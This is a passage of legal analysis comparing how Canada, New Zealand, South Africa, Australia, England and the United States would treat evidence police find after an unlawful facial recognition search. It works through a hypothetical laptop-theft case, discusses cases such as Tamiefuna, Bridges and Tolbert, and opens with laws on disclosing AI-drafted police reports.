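California has gone further than any Canadian jurisdiction. A law signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026 requires police reports written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it processed. A draft does not count as the officer's own statement, which prevents the defence from attributing the model's mistakes to the officer. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires a notice on the report and the author's certification that he checked it for accuracy.

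Canada has no equivalent statute. Some Ontario police boards have adopted general AI policies that cover this kind of tool. The York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) includes report writing and officers' notes in its definition of police operations and requires a registry of AI systems. The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* (2026) took effect in July and requires human review and approval of all AI outputs, as well as a public registry that describes each system's limitations. Neither policy requires police to save an AI draft.

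A defence lawyer could learn from a registry that a force uses Draft One, and from a label that it was used in her client's case, but she would need a saved draft to show which words came from the software. Without a statute, she has to ask for the draft early, in writing, and ask that police preserve anything the vendor still holds. If police ignore the request, they will find it much harder to argue under *La* that they did not realise the draft mattered.

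## How other countries' exclusion rules would treat the same evidence

None of the countries compared here excludes all evidence that police obtain unlawfully. They differ on who has to justify using such evidence, and on whether the judge's aim is to keep the accused's trial fair, preserve the courts' reputation or protect the public from future police misconduct.

Suppose a warehouse camera films a man loading forty stolen laptops into a van. Detectives use a commercial facial recognition program to compare a still with photographs scraped from the internet. No warrant or statute allows the search, and the detectives skip the supervisor's approval their force requires. The program correctly identifies the man as Novak. The detectives cite the match in a warrant application, adding only that Novak owns a similar van, and they find the laptops in his garage. The prosecution offers the laptops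 as evidence and never mentions the match, which was only a lead.

Nobody disputes that the laptops are reliable evidence, because their serial numbers match the warehouse's records. A Canadian judge who held that the face search breached section 8 would probably also find the garage search unlawful and apply the Grant test to the laptops. No court in the other five countries seems to have decided a case on these exact facts, so the outcomes for Novak are predictions based on each country's rule.

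### New Zealand

Section 30 of New Zealand's Evidence Act 2006 covers evidence that police obtained improperly, including evidence obtained as a result of their breach of any statute or rule of law. Once the accused raises the issue with some supporting evidence, the judge decides on the balance of probabilities whether there was an impropriety. If there was, the judge decides whether excluding the evidence would be proportionate to the impropriety, and must exclude it if so. The Act lists eight factors, including the importance of the right, whether the police acted deliberately, the quality of the evidence, the seriousness of the offence and whether police knew of a lawful method that they did not use.

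In *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), the Supreme Court of New Zealand applied this section to a photograph that police took in public. In November 2019, two detectives in West Auckland stopped a car for a routine check and impounded it because the driver was not allowed to drive. Mahia Tamiefuna, a passenger, had to get out and wait on the footpath. A detective sergeant photographed him there and uploaded one of the pictures, with his name, to the police intelligence database. The officer was not investigating any particular offence.

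Three days earlier, a camera had filmed two men at a robbery. A cap hid one man's face, but his clothes closely resembled those in the police photographs. The photographs were critical evidence against Tamiefuna, and a judge convicted him of aggravated robbery. The police had not needed facial recognition to make the connection, and the Crown tendered the photographs themselves.

On appeal, the Crown argued that anyone standing on a public footpath must expect other people to see and film them. Three of the five Supreme Court judges disagreed in a joint judgment. Tamiefuna was on the footpath only because police had made him leave the car, and ordinary security cameras are not aimed at a named person. Most importantly, the officer had taken the photograph to store it in a database for unspecified future use. The three judges treated the removal from the car, the photograph and its storage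 as a single search, and found it unlawful and unreasonable.

The Ontario trial judge in Kawall took a very different view of photographs, relying mainly on the public setting. The New Zealand judges cited another Ontario judge's remark, in a 2022 ruling that also bears Kawall's name, that being seen by a fellow citizen differs from being recorded by an agent of the state. They also quoted New Zealand's privacy commissioner and police watchdog, who wrote in a report that a digital photograph can't be treated like an officer's written note because facial recognition software can analyse it.

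New Zealand's Court of Appeal had accepted that the search was unreasonable but allowed the evidence, because it thought the intrusion was not very serious and the photographs were central to the case. The Supreme Court thought the breach was more serious, since it continued for as long as the picture stayed on the database. It accepted that the officer had acted in good faith, but thought the unclear limits of his powers should have made him more cautious, especially when he had so little reason to take the picture. In Singer, the Canadian majority had treated uncertainty about the law as a point in the officers' favour.

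New Zealand's Supreme Court held that an effective and credible system of justice required exclusion, even though the evidence was real, important and relevant to a serious offence. It relied on an earlier New Zealand case that had drawn on Grant. It quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, but the Crown decided not to proceed because it did not have enough evidence, according to the University of Auckland's *Police in the wrong over unlawful photo* (2025).

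Tamiefuna's lawyers had also surveyed Court of Appeal rulings on physical evidence from unlawful searches, and found that judges admitted the evidence 80% of the time. The Crown answered that appeal rulings are a poor sample, because prosecutors often drop evidence they expect judges to exclude and most trial rulings go unpublished. The court was unsure how much weight to give the figure and declined to reformulate the test while the country's Law Commission was recommending changes to section 30.

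Novak can use the court's emphasis on what police do with a picture, but his case is weaker than *Tamiefuna* because nobody forced him in front of a camera and the detectives were investigating a specific theft. In his favour, the detectives ignored a rule of their own force, whereas the officer in *Tamiefuna* acted in good faith, and stealing laptops is less serious than aggravated robbery. A judge could reasonably decide either way. Judging by the survey, admission is a little more likely unless the detectives knew they were breaking the law.

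### South Africa

Section 35(5) of South Africa's 1996 Constitution is the closest foreign equivalent of section 24(2). It requires a court to exclude evidence obtained in a manner that violates any right in the Bill of Rights if admitting it would make the trial unfair or would "otherwise be detrimental to the administration of justice". Trial unfairness is thus a separate ground for exclusion in South Africa, whereas Canadian courts have considered trial fairness only as part of the question of disrepute, and Grant dropped it as a separate heading.

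The fairness ground would not help Novak much. South African courts have applied it most readily when police forced an accused person to help incriminate himself. In *S v Tandwa* (2008), the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the ground can cover physical evidence that police get by beating a suspect. The police did not force Novak to do anything, and the laptops would have been in his garage whatever the police did.

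He would do better with the second ground because of *S v Pillay* (2004). Police investigating a huge cash robbery had tapped a telephone after giving a judge false information to get the authorisation. The investigation led them to stolen money hidden in the roof of a house. The money was as reliable as Novak's laptops, and a majority of the Supreme Court of Appeal found that it did not make the trial unfair. The majority still excluded the evidence of the discovery, because admitting it would have rewarded conduct that damaged the administration of justice.

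If the detectives had hidden the face search from the judge who issued the warrant, *Pillay* would be a strong precedent for excluding the laptops. It is a weaker precedent if they described the match honestly. A South African judge would then weigh how serious the intrusion was against the public's interest in convicting thieves. Some judges have worried that a public living with high levels of violent crime would lose faith in courts that let guilty people go.

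The South African section is also wider than its Canadian counterpart, which matters for database searches. In *S v Mthembu* (2008), police tortured an accomplice, who then led them to a stolen vehicle and a metal box from a robbery. The Supreme Court of Appeal excluded this evidence against Mthembu, even though the police had violated someone else's rights, because the section refers to any right in the Bill of Rights and not only the accused's own. Kawall could not rely on the privacy of the 192 other people in his candidate list in Canada, but Novak could at least try to make that kind of argument in South Africa.

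He could also argue that the company violated the right to privacy when it scraped the pictures, because South Africa's Bill of Rights binds private persons as well as the state where the nature of the right allows it. That argument is very hard to make under the Canadian Charter. The violation might not be closely enough connected to the laptops, though, since the company was collecting pictures of faces long before the warehouse robbery.

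### Australia

Australia's uniform Evidence Acts apply in the federal courts and in several states and territories. Under section 138, a court must exclude improperly or unlawfully obtained evidence unless the reasons for admitting it outweigh the objection to how it was obtained. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Exclusion of improperly or illegally obtained evidence*, the accused must first establish the impropriety or illegality. The party that wants to use the evidence, usually the prosecution, must then persuade the court to admit it.

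Before the Acts, the accused had to do both. The older rule came from *Bunning v Cross* (1978), in which a traffic officer made a driver take a breath test without legal grounds. The High Court held that the result should be admitted because the officer had made an honest mistake. Andrew Choo, an evidence scholar, describes Australia as a pioneer among common law countries outside the United States because that line of cases let judges exclude evidence on public policy grounds, regardless of whether the trial was fair.

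Under section 138, a breach of any Australian law is enough for Novak, and conduct that was merely improper may be too. Novak does not need to show that police violated a constitutional right or that the face search intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Kawall would have met this threshold without arguing about the privacy of his face, because the officer in his case contravened a street-check regulation. In 2021, Australia's information commissioner found that the Australian Federal Police had breached their privacy obligations by trying Clearview AI's software without first assessing its effect on privacy. A Canadian court would treat such a failure as relevant only after finding a Charter breach, but in Australia it could be the illegality that triggers section 138.

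Proving a connection may then be harder than in Canada. Section 138 applies to evidence obtained "in consequence of" the wrong, so a link in time or context is not enough. Novak can show a causal link between the match and the laptops, because police found the laptops under a warrant based mostly on the match. But he would need to explain how the missing privacy assessment led police to the laptops, and the prosecution would say police would have run the same search after completing the assessment.

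The High Court of Australia's *Kadir v The Queen; Grech v The Queen* (2020) is the nearest Australian precedent. Someone acting for an animal-protection group secretly and unlawfully filmed a greyhound trainer's property, and the recordings appeared to show live rabbits being used as bait. The group gave the recordings to the RSPCA, an animal-welfare charity with investigative powers, which used them to get a search warrant. The prosecution wanted to tender the recordings, the items inspectors found under the warrant and some alleged admissions.

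The High Court excluded the recordings and admitted the rest of the evidence. It held that judges must weigh each item separately, since a warrant search that followed from someone else's illegality is less objectionable than the illegality itself. One factor in section 138 is what QLS Proctor's *High Court casenotes* (2020) describes as the difficulty of obtaining the evidence without breaking the law. The court clarified that this difficulty does not ordinarily favour admitting evidence from a party who broke the law on purpose. Otherwise, the better an owner secured private land, the more licence people would have to film there illegally.

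On this approach, an Australian court could exclude the match and admit the laptops. But the inspectors in *Kadir* had not taken part in the filming, whereas in Novak's case the same detectives ran the face search and swore the application. If the detectives knew they needed approval, the prosecution would find it much harder to meet its burden. If they had made an honest mistake, the laptops would probably be admitted, as the breath result should have been in *Bunning*.

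Australian judges must consider probative value, meaning how much the evidence could prove, which is not quite the same as reliability. In *IMM v The Queen* (2016), the High Court held that a judge assessing probative value must generally assume that the jury will accept the evidence. In the Court's example, a witness identifies someone briefly glimpsed in fog. The judge assumes that the witness is truthful and believable, but can still find the identification too weak to matter. A judge could likewise discount a face match because the still was blurred, but would have less room than a Canadian judge to discount it on the ground that the program often makes mistakes. This does not affect the laptops, whose probative value is obvious.

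### England

Novak's prospects are worst in England. Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), a judge may exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would have "such an adverse effect on the fairness of the proceedings" that the court ought not to admit it. How police obtained the evidence matters only insofar as it affects the fairness of the trial. Neither side formally bears a burden of proof on this question, as the High Court explained in the extradition case *Saifi* (2001).

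In *R v Khan* (1996), police had attached a listening device to the outside of a house without the owner's knowledge or statutory authority. They recorded a visitor admitting his part in importing heroin. The House of Lords upheld his conviction, even assuming that police had violated his right to respect for private life. The European Court of Human Rights later found that police had violated this right, but did not find his trial unfair, because he could challenge the recording's authenticity and its use.

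English judges have been stricter about tricks that produce a confession. In *R v Mason* (1987), detectives lied to an arson suspect and his solicitor, saying they had found his fingerprint on a piece of glass from the scene. He confessed, and the Court of Appeal held that the judge should have excluded the confession. A suspect who confessed after police falsely told him that "the computer is certain" could make the same argument. The detectives in Novak's case obtained only laptops, and the way police obtained them does not change what they show.

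Novak would probably cite the best-known English ruling on facial recognition, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police in Cardiff had mounted cameras on a van and compared the faces of passers-by, in real time, with a watchlist of several hundred people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed they had scanned his face twice, once while shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. The system almost immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match.

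The Court of Appeal held that the scans were unlawful. The rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it assumed that the interference was lawful. The force also breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor would not reveal its training data, but the court held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate, finding that their effect on him was negligible.

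In *Bridges*, the court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but it did not consider how a criminal court should treat the resulting evidence under section 78. Bridges had brought a civil challenge, and nobody had arrested or prosecuted him, so there was no evidence to exclude. The ruling also concerned live scanning of crowds and did not settle the law on running one crime-scene picture through a gallery. That kind of search affects fewer people when the picture is taken, although it may cover millions.

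A judge could accept that the detectives' search of the scraped gallery was as unlawful as the Cardiff scans and still let the jury see the laptops. The House of Lords left the same kind of choice to the trial judge when police had unlawfully kept a man's DNA profile on their database. The laptops are reliable evidence, Novak can contest how they got into his garage, and the face search did not impair his ability to defend himself. A judge would realistically exclude the laptops only if the police had acted in serious bad faith.

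### United States

American courts exclude evidence to deter police from violating the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. They also use deterrence to justify exceptions to the rule, whereas *Grant* treats it as no more than a possible side effect of exclusion. The Supreme Court extended the rule to state prosecutions in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), after Cleveland officers forced their way into Dollree Mapp's home and found books and pictures that Ohio law banned as obscene.

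American courts usually admit evidence if excluding it would not deter police misconduct. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors can use evidence that police found while reasonably relying on a judge's warrant, even if the warrant is later ruled invalid. *Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this good-faith exception to a mistake in a police database. Officers found drugs and a gun when they arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn months earlier without updating its database. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence by five votes to four because the error was isolated negligence.

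Novak first has to show that the detectives violated the Fourth Amendment. Breaking the force's approval rule is not enough, since in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) the US Supreme Court refused to exclude drugs that officers had found after an arrest that state law did not allow. The Court has not ruled that comparing a face with a gallery is a search. Novak would have a stronger argument against the warrant, because he could argue that a match and a similar van do not amount to probable cause, the American standard for a warrant. Even if he won that argument, he might still lose the motion, because detectives who told the judge candidly about the match could say that they had relied on the judge's decision.

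But *Leon* does not protect an officer who misled the judge. That is the issue in a Cleveland murder prosecution, the closest real case to Novak's.

### State v. Tolbert

In February 2024, a man followed Blake Story along a Cleveland street, robbed him and shot him twice. Street cameras recorded the shooting, but the footage was too poor to identify anyone. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man who resembled the shooter in build, hair, clothing and walk leave the area of an apartment building near the scene and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's camera to a regional police intelligence office, the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which ran them through Clearview AI. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, two of which showed Qeyeon Tolbert.

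The detective wrote in the warrant application that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" and that the man was on parole at an apartment in the building. The application did not mention facial recognition or the pictures of other people. It also left out the Fusion Center's disclaimer that results were only investigative leads, which officers had to verify independently and nobody should use in a court filing. Officers searched the apartment, arrested Tolbert and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit like the one the gunman had worn.

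The judge held a hearing under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), which lets an accused person challenge the honesty of a warrant application. He never held one on whether the software was reliable enough to be evidence, because the prosecutors did not plan to tell the jury about the match. On January 9, 2025, he suppressed everything from the apartment. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable", and said that a judge who had known this would have seen a red flag.

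The state appealed, and in September 2025 the Court of Appeals of Ohio reversed the ruling in *State v. Tolbert*, without holding that the evidence was admissible. Under *Franks*, Tolbert had to prove that the detective had made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that without it the application fell short of probable cause. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so. The trial judge had not made findings on either point or decided whether the detective had presented his own inference, that a likely match was an identification, as fact. The appeal court sent the case back for those findings.

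The ACLU of Ohio reports that on January 6, 2026, the trial judge made the findings on falsity and probable cause and excluded the evidence again. The state appealed three days later. The appeal court does not seem to have ruled by early December, so the suppression order stands for now without a higher court's approval.

The outcome probably depends on whether the warrant application shows probable cause without the identification. In the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), four organisations supporting Tolbert argue that it does not. The state can reasonably answer that a warrant to search an apartment requires a connection between the crime and the place, and does not strictly need a name. Police had seen the gunman run towards the building, and six days later they saw a man who looked like him go in and out of a front entrance that opened directly into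 the apartment. Tolbert's lawyers reply that cameras on the night of the murder showed the gunman entering another building a few doors away, but not that one. Without the identification, the connection rests on a resemblance in build, hair, clothing and walk.

*Tolbert* is about what the detective told the judge, so whichever side wins, it will not decide whether police may run a face search without a warrant. The tracksuit and pistol would be just as inadmissible if Clearview had been right every time. An American judge would probably admit the laptops if Novak's detectives wrote in their warrant application that a program had returned his picture as a possible match. If they wrote instead that an unnamed source had identified him, they would have the same problem as the detective in Cleveland, and a van like the one in the video would not be enough to justify the warrant.

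### Novak's laptops in each system

The table assumes that a court finds the face search unlawful and that the application described the match honestly, except where noted in the last column.

| System | Who bears the burden | Whether reliability counts | Likely outcome for the laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, section 24(2) | The accused, for the breach, the link and disrepute | Yes, in the third line of inquiry | Uncertain. Exclusion is likelier if police knew that they needed authority. |
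| New Zealand, section 30 | The accused must raise the impropriety with some evidence. The judge then weighs proportionality. | Yes, as part of the quality of the evidence | Uncertain, with admission slightly likelier if police acted in good faith |
| South Africa, section 35(5) | The accused usually raises the violation. Courts treat the two grounds as a value judgment, not a matter of proof. | Yes, but reliable evidence can still harm the administration of justice | Uncertain. Exclusion is likely if police misled the judge who issued the warrant. |
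| Australia, section 138 | The accused, for the impropriety. The prosecution must then justify admission. | Only partly, through probative value | Admission after an honest mistake. Exclusion is a real possibility if police broke the law deliberately. |
| England, section 78 | Neither side formally | Yes, because unreliable evidence can make a trial unfair | Admission, unless police acted in serious bad faith |
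| United States, exclusionary rule | The accused must prove that the application was false or that the warrant lacked probable cause. The prosecution must prove good faith. | Not for exclusion itself. The reliability of the match affects probable cause. | Admission. Exclusion is likely if police hid the face search and had too little other evidence. |
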